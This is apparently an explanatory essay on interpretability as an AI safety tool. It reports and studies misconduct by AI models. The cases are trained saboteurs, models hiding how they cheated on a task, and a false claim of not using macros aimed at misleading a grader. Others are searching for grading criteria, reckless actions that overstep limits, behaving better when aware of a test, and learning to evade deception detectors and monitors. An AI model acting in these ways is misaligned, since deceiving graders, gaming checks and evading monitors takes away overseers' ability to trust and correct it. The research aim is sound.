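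Anthropic has also tested its pre-release audit, which relies mainly on the model's behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher had two hours to judge all five. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

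Nobody needed interpretability for this, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions. One saboteur stated its goal of sabotage in its written reasoning. Even so, the automated auditor identified only one of the three without human help. It had recorded clear examples from the other two, but these disappeared from its overall summary among many conversations with milder faults. Treutlein and colleagues say a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes or if it noticed it was being audited.

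### What Anthropic reports from inside its models

Anthropic publishes a system card on the abilities and risks of each new model, and these reports now include studies of the model's internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitored activations during training. It chose sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, periodically sampled records of the model's work, and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged records into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, the model had searched through files for the criteria it would be scored on while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. Anthropic says it never used the features directly as a training signal, a practice that could teach a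 model to look harmless to the monitor.

In another episode, Anthropic told an early version of the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote too broad a search, which returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the answer and disguised how it had found it.

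The features helped researchers tell an accident from a deception, as developers would need to do. But anyone who read the model's written reasoning could have caught this deception, because the model stated its concern about looking suspicious. Another episode is better evidence for interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but used one and added a line to its program claiming that it had not. Natural-language descriptions of the model's activations characterized this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader.

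Researchers can check some descriptions against independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

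Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with the texts the model had been reading and found a substantial rate of false statements, which stayed about the same throughout training. A description might name a particular Korean king when the text only discussed his dynasty. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and so were statements that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text. The researchers could not check claims about what a model intends in this way, so it is an assumption that the descriptions report a model's unspoken reasoning as accurately as they report the text. That assumption matters most for a deceptive model.

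A feature's label may also be a poor guide to what it does. In one case, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while an early version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model usually refused to continue instead of becoming more reckless. When Anthropic weakened it, the model also stopped searching, but went about the task by ordinary means. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the idea that the action is wrong, so anyone using it as an alarm would need to find out whether an alarm came before misconduct or before a refusal.

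Later system cards contain similar findings. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions cross a line. This is a useful warning, but it does not show that the model has hidden aims, because the goals in these episodes came from users.

### Probes and awareness of tests

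If a model can recognise tests, developers want to know how often it does so, including when it does not mention it. The simplest detector is a linear probe. Anthropic built one for Mythos Preview from pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, one of which also states that it is a test:

v = (average activations with the statement) − (average activations without it)

score = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …

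The list of activations on a new input is x. Suppose a model has two activations, which average (3, 1) for prompts with the statement and (1, 1) for prompts without it. Then v is the difference, (2, 0). A new input with activations (4, 5) scores 8, and one with (1, 5) scores 2, so the first looks more like a test. The calculation takes so little compute that a developer could run it on everything a model does.

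Anthropic's probe was noisy, and its scores agreed only weakly with a second method, in which a model describes the activations in words. Smith and colleagues found that probes detect harmful requests very well, but for that task researchers can collect thousands of examples with reliable labels. For awareness of tests, and still more for hidden aims, they have to make up the examples. A probe trained on made-up examples may learn to detect prompts that mention testing instead of a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

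With the second method, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 7.6 per cent of the turns in its automated audits of Mythos Preview, and most of these turns contained no mention of a test. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. It found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary work inside the company. Anthropic had already removed audits that openly referred to testing, so the model was presumably responding to something else that made the remaining audits look artificial.

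Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such measurements respond sensibly to changes in the input. They studied 16 sets of tests for Claude Opus 4.6. In ten of them, the descriptions showed awareness in more than 5 per cent of conversations, and in seven of these the model never mentioned a test. The researchers then rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just run an experiment. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11 sets they rewrote, which is fairly good evidence that the method detects something real. However, the method does not give the actual rate of awareness. On one test it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because it read only 50 points in each long answer.

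Developers can also try to suppress the awareness and see whether behaviour changes. They do this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs:

h′ = h − s × N × v/‖v‖

In this formula, h is the list of activations, v is the pattern that separates prompts that mention testing from matched prompts that do not, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and N is the typical length of the activations. The strength s was at most 0.1 for Opus 4.6, so each change was at most a tenth of that typical length. Researchers found that larger changes could make the model incoherent.

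If a model behaves well only because it thinks it is in a test, steering of this kind should make it behave worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes such experiments, and the company repeated them for Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's conclusion for that model: the steering modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that checking whether it is in a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the check would also protect against real misuse. Mowshowitz remarked that it should not be very difficult to find out which is true.

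When Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, deceptive behaviour reportedly rose more than for any earlier model. Anthropic rated this moderately concerning and released the model.

These experiments can produce evidence that no ordinary test could, because they change how the model represents its situation without changing the prompt. They are better at exposing a problem than at ruling one out, since a model that still behaves well may be honest or may have kept some of its awareness despite the steering. Mowshowitz noted that steering Opus 4.6 reduced its spoken awareness but, by some measurements, had little effect on its unspoken awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that the steering did reduce unspoken awareness on the three sets of tests where there was much of it to begin with.

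### Who can check the findings

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Outside organisations tested Mythos Preview for risks including loss of control, but Anthropic itself did the studies of the model's internals in the system card. Outsiders cannot repeat those studies because they do not have the weights. Sometimes even the behaviour is hard to reproduce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an experiment in which Opus 4.6 picked even numbers, against the user's request, when a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers. The effect did not appear when the researchers used the model through Anthropic's public service.

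Claude models also do much of the judging. They sort the flagged records, grade the descriptions of activations and decide whether an automated auditor has succeeded. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* objects that evaluators from the same family as the model may agree because they share assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested, and that reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down. The paper claims that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

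Sheshadri and colleagues published their 56 models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code and autoencoders for several open models. Outsiders can use these to measure how reliable the methods are, but they still cannot check whether Anthropic interpreted its own models correctly.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Many people in AI safety have argued that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, or even the only one. They reason that a deceptive AI could easily say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. Neel Nanda used to believe this, but in 2025 he argued that it applies a double standard, because people focus on the deep flaws of behavioural tests and overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9 per cent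 chance of stopping a catastrophe.

Several of Nanda's reasons concern missing information. Sparse autoencoders leave errors, and models also seem to combine some clean, understandable mechanisms with a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that an important ability such as deception would be in the clean part, but could not be sure. A capable AI might also learn to organise its computation so that researchers' tools could not read it.

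Another weakness is that nobody has an independent record of what a large model is computing, so researchers rely on indirect measures of whether they have understood it. The auditing games avoid this problem by giving a model a hidden aim that is known in advance, but only for the models altered in this way.

Nanda's most important point is that researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have overlooked one. He asked whether they would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before a fruitless search became reassuring. No current method comes near even 90 per cent for a large language model. He was therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

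He did not conclude that the work is pointless. Developers could scan everything a model does with probes that need little compute, and run slower, more compute-intensive checks when a probe flags something. Interpretability could also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers could then verify in other ways, as they did when Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. Even a mediocre detector helps if its mistakes differ from those of the other checks. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of deceptive models and an internal check misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 10 per cent escape both, but if the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, it adds nothing.

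Parts of this argument have good replies. In auditing games, behavioural and internal methods sometimes fail on different models. In one case, the natural-language descriptions revealed an objective that agents without them could not identify. Planning a deception also probably takes several steps of reasoning, and the J-lens experiments suggest that Claude's multi-step reasoning depends on a small part of its activations that people can read. If that remains true of more capable models, researchers might not need to understand 99 per cent of a network to find a plan inside it. Nanda himself was not very confident about the long run, because he could not predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems might achieve as interpretability researchers.

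As the calculation with the imaginary detector showed, a search that finds nothing can also be reassuring even if researchers don't fully understand the model, provided they know how often their tools catch deceptive ones. That rate currently depends heavily on how the model was made. In *AuditBench*, the auditor found the hidden behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, averaged over all the tools. Nobody knows how hard it would be to catch a model that had learned by itself to hide its aims, and it could be harder than the hardest group.

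## Does understanding a network let developers repair or redesign it?

Auditors who find a hidden aim in a model can discard the model and train another, as Olah suggested, but the next one may have the same fault. HRAD's founders expected understanding to allow more than this, because someone who builds a machine on known principles can choose how it works and predict what changing one part will do. To get similar control over trained networks, developers could train them in a way that keeps their workings simple, or alter the workings of an existing one.

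### Deliberate design

Olah hoped that interpretability would change how people build models as well as how they check them. According to Hubinger's 2019 account, Olah complained that machine learning researchers try many techniques, keep whatever does well on benchmarks and seldom find out why. With better tools, they could work out why a model succeeds or fails and use the answer to choose the next change, which Olah called deliberate design. He imagined many researchers cataloguing the circuits that recur across networks instead of building new models. One such circuit detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combines the two to recognise a dog facing either way.

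He also expected attitudes to change. People who have only seen builders pile up wood to make a bridge may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have watched an engineer calculate the loads, they will notice when nobody has done so.

With HRAD, MIRI wanted to find the principles before building the machine, whereas with deliberate design, Olah wanted to learn principles from networks that already work and apply them to the next one. Gradient descent would still set the weights, so designers would choose better training conditions but not the mechanism itself.

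Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has a similar goal that it calls intentional design. Its essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's testers noticed before the release that the model seemed "off", but they had no tool for tracing that impression to a cause, the way a programmer can trace a bug. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument, and the essay mostly describes what such tools should do, not what they have done.

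### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. A zero weight is the same as no connection, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. This made the network less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

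Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After every step of gradient descent, the training program keeps a set number of the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and the program keeps two weights, only 0.9 and −0.7 stay nonzero. The number kept shrinks over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Only about a quarter of the activations at each point can be nonzero.

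To see whether sparsity made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a search program looked for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes (single neurons or similarly small parts), that could do it while every other node was held at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which is what a model scores if it always gives the right answer a probability of 86 per cent. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers instead held only the circuit's nodes at their averages, performance on the tasks collapsed.

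The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. The 2022 name circuit contained 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, whereas Gao says in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one.

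Another circuit decides whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold, so the same brackets produce a lower average in a longer text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model closes both, but in 20 tokens they average 0.1 and it closes only one. The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would make this mistake on long nested lists, and the complete network did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers deduced from the mechanism when it would fail, which is what HRAD's coverage requirement calls for, on a small scale.

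### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Better software could reduce this gap, but Gao and colleagues think some of it is permanent. Current chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers, and when the nonzero weights are scattered, most of those multiplications are by zero. The researchers do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

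For a network of a given size, more zero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. But Barez and colleagues note that such models remain hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Restricting the activations instead of the weights may carry a smaller penalty. The experiments in *Sparse Transformer* indicate that a moderate increase in width can make up for extremely sparse activations.

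The work also involves limited design. The model learned to average its brackets in training, without being instructed to, and a programmer who wanted a reliable counter would not have chosen that method. Gao does not present the work as a new way to build AI. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train a special model a downside, which he accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

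It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond brackets and quotation marks. In a comment on the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Are the small circuits real?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Like OpenAI, he found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. He then gave the search program a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. A model has no reason to learn this rule, yet the program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The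 sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.

Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples he gave the search program, the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the gender of the first name, which is the right rule, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name, which is the wrong one. The full model gave the correct pronoun in 81 per cent of sentences whose two names had the same gender, so it must have been using something close to the right rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that met his standard. Many of those circuits followed the wrong rule, so anyone who relied on them would have mispredicted the model's behaviour on new sentences.

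Drori blames the search program, not sparse training. The program chooses which nodes to switch off, so it can find combinations whose removal happens to push the answer the right way. This weakens Gao and colleagues' defence of ablation, that an unfamiliar state should harm performance much more often than help it. That may be true of a state picked at random, but the search program selects states that help. OpenAI's circuits may suffer less from this than Drori's. He set the unwanted nodes to zero to get smaller circuits, but later thought that averages, which OpenAI used, might have been more faithful. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested a stricter test, in which an opposing program chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off to make the circuit fail.

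Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speaking". They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent.

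| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights that most affected the sparse models had such a rule. Sparse training evidently helps a great deal. Still, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no short description that passed the test, and the rules cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

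### Carrying the method over to existing models

A readable new model does little to help developers understand one already in use unless the two are linked. Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to a dense one with "bridges", small translators between the two models' activations at every layer. They trained the sparse model together with its bridges so that either model could take over from the other partway through a computation. They gave both models text with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the quote type to "single", and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building a sparse counterpart that covers only one important subject, such as deception, because covering everything a frontier model does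 would take too many resources.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, don't train a second model at all. They replace a matrix of weights W with the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new intermediate unit, which researchers can study and ablate separately. Suppose each of four inputs connects to each of four outputs with the same weight, making 16 connections. One intermediate unit that sums the inputs and passes the total to each output does the same job with eight. Real weight matrices are less regular, so AB only approximates them. The method chooses A and B to keep the error small on activations that the model actually produces.

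Yan and colleagues produced circuits with fewer connections than rival methods did at the same accuracy, using less than 1 per cent as much data. They replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, but this required some further training to correct the accumulated errors. Their tasks were simple and included the name task from 2022.

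Removing connections from a network does not always make its computation simpler. According to *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing weights from a transformer that processes images made its weights more modular, meaning that they divided more cleanly into separate groups, but did not make its computation more modular.

### Editing and steering

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the hope that developers could find the circuits responsible for faults such as dishonesty and redesign them. The XOR network shows how this could work. Its output unit has a weight of −1 on the AND unit. If its owner wanted it to compute OR instead, they could change that weight to 0, and anyone who understood the network could be sure of the result in advance. The repair is easy because each unit has one function and nothing else in the network depends on it.

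Researchers can make comparable changes to language models with less understanding than this suggests. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the layers where a GPT model recalls facts, then altered the weights of a single layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A year later Peter Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact this way did not help predict which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that researchers understand how the model works.

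Editing features gives a developer more information to work with, since each feature has a label. IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, describes a method that a team from Northeastern University, MIT and the Technion published in 2025. The team traced which autoencoder features drive a model's prediction and then edited those pathways. Their best-known example was a classifier meant to recognise people's professions, which had learned to rely on gender because the two were correlated in its training data. People inspected the features it used and removed those related to gender. The classifier then relied much more on profession, although nobody had given it examples that separated the two. This repaired a real fault, but it required a person to recognise the problem and an autoencoder with features that represented it. Earlier results on harmful intent suggest that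 developers cannot count on having such features.

Steering, which Anthropic used to suppress its models' awareness of being tested, is a temporary repair. A developer can switch it on or off, but the fault stays in the weights and comes back when the steering stops. The labels given to features can also be misleading. For example, strengthening the feature labeled as unsafe code made Mythos Preview refuse.

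### Giving a network a new goal

In 2022, John Wentworth proposed a much more ambitious repair, which he called "Just Retarget the Search". He assumed that a capable network would contain a general-purpose search process, which looks for plans to achieve whatever goal it is given. He also assumed that the network would have its own concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and connect them so that the search pursued the concept. They would not need a training method that reliably produces good goals, because they would set the goal after training.

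If this worked, it would supply much of what interpretability lacks on HRAD's first requirement. Instead of writing a mathematical definition of what people want, developers would only need to recognise a good enough version of it inside the network.

Rohin Shah thought that the systems people care about probably don't contain a search of this kind. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and then most of the skill lies in whatever proposes them. If the proposals suit the old goal, using a new goal to choose among them changes little. Another participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible could change the target of the search, but the heuristics would no longer help. Wentworth expected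 a general search to generate new heuristics for whatever goal it received. He agreed that most of the difficulty would lie in specifying the problem.

Shah also pointed out that retargeting needs very good tools, while other safety methods benefit from even poor ones. In debate, for example, AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a judge, and even a crude sign that an opponent is thinking about pathogens would be useful. Another objection was that a deceptive network would try to hide its goal, so retargeting would have to happen before the network became able to do this.

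The closest demonstrations of repair or redesign come from small networks. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position, and could sometimes steer the mouse to a place they chose by altering those channels. This changed the network's representation of the cheese's location, not its general goal.

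### When a warning sign becomes a training target

Developers could also use interpretability during training. Olah and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that people might give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, so that it learned to do the right thing for the right reasons. According to Hubinger, Olah compared this to teachers asking students to show their work. Olah's team immediately saw the danger that a model trained to look right when examined with a particular tool may learn to fool that tool.

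Training a model against a deception detector can teach it to evade the detector, even if the model has no intention of doing so. Suppose developers have 1,000 models, of which 100 are deceptive, and a detector that flags 80 of those and no honest ones. If they discard the 80, then 20 of the remaining 920 are deceptive, or about 2 per cent. Suppose they instead penalise every model for being flagged and train until the detector flags none. Gradient descent lowers the penalty in whatever way is easiest. If half of the 80 become honest and the other half become undetectable, 60 of the 1,000 models are deceptive and the detector finds none of them. Deception is less common than before training, but passing the detector is now weaker evidence of honesty, and the developers can't measure how much weaker.

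In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and stated its intention to do so in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Penalising a model for its activations would create the same incentive to hide cheating, though activations may be harder to disguise than words.

One answer is to keep the detector out of training and use it only as a monitor, which was Anthropic's policy for its feature-based monitoring of Mythos Preview. Other proposals allow a limited use:

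- **Discarding outputs.** *Is Interpretability All We Need?* suggests a warning light for undesirable traits such as villainy. If it comes on while a model is writing a comic, nobody need worry. If it comes on while the model is planning a disarmament conference, the developer throws the text away and has the model start again. The weights do not change, so the model learns nothing about the detector.
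- **Choosing between training methods.** A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that picking whichever method sets off fewer alarms is safer than training on the alarms directly. In ARC's terms, a choice among ten finished models applies only about 3.3 bits of optimisation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight many thousands of times. A developer who made enough such choices would still end up with the same problem.
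- **Supplying the trait from outside.** In 2025 Anthropic researchers found patterns of activation for traits such as flattery. They added the pattern to a model's activations while training it on data that tended to produce the trait, and took it away afterwards. Because the pattern already supplied the flattery, training had less reason to build it into the weights.

The last of these is a more promising way to shape training than the others because it never rewards a model for looking harmless. But it only works for traits that developers know about and can find a pattern for.

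The same commenter saw this as the main reason to aim for complete understanding. A developer who knows why an alarm went off can correct the cause, such as a batch of bad training data, instead of suppressing the alarm. Another participant thought even this understated the problem, because a sufficiently capable AI might encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to inspect.

### MIRI's objection

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against relying on interpretability. He accepted for the sake of argument that researchers might learn to read a moderately capable system and discover that it was planning to kill people. They would then know not to run it, but they would not know how to build a more capable system without such a plan, and if one company held back, a less careful one could go ahead. He also argued that training against signs of bad thoughts partly selects for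 bad thoughts that are harder to see. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky again argue that seeing a dangerous plan inside an AI does not give developers the means to make a safe one.

The argument is correct that HRAD was meant to produce a method of construction and that a detector is not one. But detection may not be the end of the process. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, for example, descriptions of its activations led researchers to faulty training data, which they could then correct. Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, a program that lets a programmer watch software step by step. A programmer who can only test software from outside learns a little from each attempt, but a debugger may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. If developers can find and correct faults many times in systems too weak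 to do serious harm, they might learn which training methods produce bad aims and stop using them.

Whether that would be enough depends on whether the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones, a question on which Dewey and Soares disagreed. The evidence so far concerns ordinary faults, such as answers in the wrong language and a classifier that relied on gender. Nobody has found a hidden plan that arose on its own in a model, traced it to its source and trained a successor without it.

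Olah suggested one way to avoid needing a safe successor. Developers could train a network only to make predictions, never let it act, and study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. People would then use that knowledge themselves. Hubinger reports that Olah called this microscope AI and doubted it could compete with systems that act on their own. It might be viable for a while if the leading developers were far ahead of everyone else. It would not address Yudkowsky's point about less careful companies, which is partly political and has no technical answer.

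### Does interpretability speed up AI?

Developers who understand a network well enough to repair it may also understand it well enough to make it more powerful. Soares supports interpretability research, but in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* he urges researchers to keep their findings private once they could significantly advance AI capabilities. He acknowledges that secrecy slows research down, and as a compromise he suggests a group of people from different organisations who share findings freely with one another and commit not to use them to advance capabilities.

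*a rocket interpretability analogy* raises the same worry. It notes that the United States spent 4.4 per cent of its federal budget on the space race at its peak, and that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The analogy suggests that AI companies may value interpretability partly because it can show them how to get more out of their models. Critics often mention Hyena, a 2023 design meant to replace attention with something that needs less computation. Its paper cited Anthropic's research on how transformers copy patterns, though the citation does not show that the research was necessary.

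Olah agreed that interpretability probably speeds up progress and that this is a drawback. According to Hubinger, Olah argued that the effect depends on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than an automated search through possible designs can find. If they can, capabilities advance faster, but the field also moves towards deliberate design, which Olah expected to help alignment considerably. If they cannot, interpretability does not speed up progress, and developers can still use it for auditing. Olah bet that the benefit would be larger than the harm.

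That bet assumes that companies which learn to design more capable models from interpretability will also use it to make them safer, and nothing forces them to. Soares's proposal doesn't need this assumption, but it does require researchers to recognise a dangerous insight before they publish it. The weight-sparse models are an easy case for both men because they are the clearest step towards networks that people can read, and no company would adopt them to get ahead, since they need at least 100 times the compute of a dense model to match its ability.

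## How far can human understanding of learned networks go, and how soon?

Olah bets on deliberate design and Soares worries about dangerous insights, but both assume that people can come to understand networks much better than they do now. Some researchers doubt this, arguing that networks contain too much detail, that the only way to predict a complex system is to run it, or that very capable networks will use concepts people don't have. Others see no fixed limit but expect powerful AI to arrive before researchers are ready for it.

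### Too much detail for one person

A language model has to predict text on almost any subject, so training packs a great deal of detail about the world into its weights. Partly for this reason, the commenter who questioned Gao's goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought full understanding was unattainable. The commenter had once hoped that good arguments short of proof would be enough, but two findings had made this look hard in practice. Networks compensate for damage. In the name circuit, for example, backup heads took over when other heads were disabled. Some heads also lower the probability of the answer that other heads raise. In both cases, removing a part gives a misleading picture of what it contributes.

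Filan's comparison with laptops came from an exchange with Rohin Shah, who pointed out that engineers build laptops to be understandable and that people have written good teaching materials about them. Trained networks have neither advantage. The comparison is evidence only against one person understanding a whole system. A team might be able to understand a whole network if it can be divided into parts.

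Shah also worried about the cost. He estimated that training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Olah's team had spent around ten person-years, or $2.5 million, on understanding one classifier, which is 50,000 times as much. Shah expected later efforts to be cheaper, but he guessed that even if Filan's research on dividing networks into modules went perfectly, understanding a network might still cost 100 times as much as training it. He admitted that he had no basis for this number.

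Filan replied that the ratio should improve as networks grow. He used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that show how a language model's loss falls as developers add resources. In the version he used, the loss is proportional to C^−0.05 when computing power C is the limit, and to N^−0.08 when the number of parameters N is the limit. If both limits apply equally,

C^−0.05 = N^−0.08, so C = N^1.6

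A network with 10 times as many parameters would then need about 40 times as much computing power to train. If explaining it took only 10 times as much work, explaining would take a quarter as much work relative to training as before. Filan was not sure that he could combine the two formulas this way. Shah accepted the estimate for training but doubted that the work of explaining a network would grow only in proportion to its size. ARC's experience supports his doubt, since it fully explained a network with 10 parameters but got stuck at 432. However, those networks were packed tightly into a few units, and Filan was hoping for networks that training had made modular.

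Shah's other objection was that descriptions of a network's parts are never quite right. Programmers understand every line they write, and their programs still have bugs. Filan made an untested suggestion to retrain each part of a network until it matched its description. The remaining errors would then probably be largely unrelated, and would be more likely to make the network worse at its job than dangerous.

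### How much is enough

Researchers who don't try to explain everything a model does have to decide how much to explain. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between researchers, one participant argued for explaining about 99 per cent of a large model's performance. As with an autoencoder's reconstructions, a high percentage can still mean a large loss of ability, because even GPT-2 small gets most of the way from a crude baseline to GPT-4's performance at predicting text. On the participant's rough figures, an explanation that recovered less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would describe something no better than GPT-3.5. Whatever makes a new model dangerous could easily be in the unexplained part.

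Explanations of single parts fell far below that standard. One unusually thorough study examined an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. The study's description accounted for 77 per cent of the head's effect, and a more specific version accounted for only 30 to 40 per cent.

Another participant found the argument compelling but did not accept the threshold. They argued that GPT-4 gets some crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, and that explaining those things might be enough. They also expected a model to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, which would put 99 per cent out of reach. A good test suggested in the dialogue is to add an explanation derived from a large model to a small one, and see whether the small model closes 80 per cent of the gap on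 a task where the large one is far better. An explanation that passed would have captured something that the small model lacks.

Whether the unexplained remainder matters depends on the network. One participant in another online discussion pointed out that engineers leave quantum mechanics out of bridge calculations because the bridge will not search for cases where the simpler theory fails. The participant later accepted that this reassurance does not hold if a model is trying to deceive the people who study it.

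### Predicting a system without running it

Peter Park, who has a research background in biology and social science, argued in 2022 for a more fundamental limit. He thought that very capable AI systems interacting with the world would probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can skip their intermediate steps. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without working through every moment in between, but ecologists cannot do this for an invasive species, because each interaction changes the conditions for the next. If Park is right, the most efficient way to predict what such an AI system would do in a situation is to put it in exactly that situation, and data about its internals would not provide a more efficient way.

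Park cited the Human Brain Project as a warning. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted this $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its individual neurons up. He considered it a predictable failure and thought that explaining large models circuit by circuit might fail in the same way.

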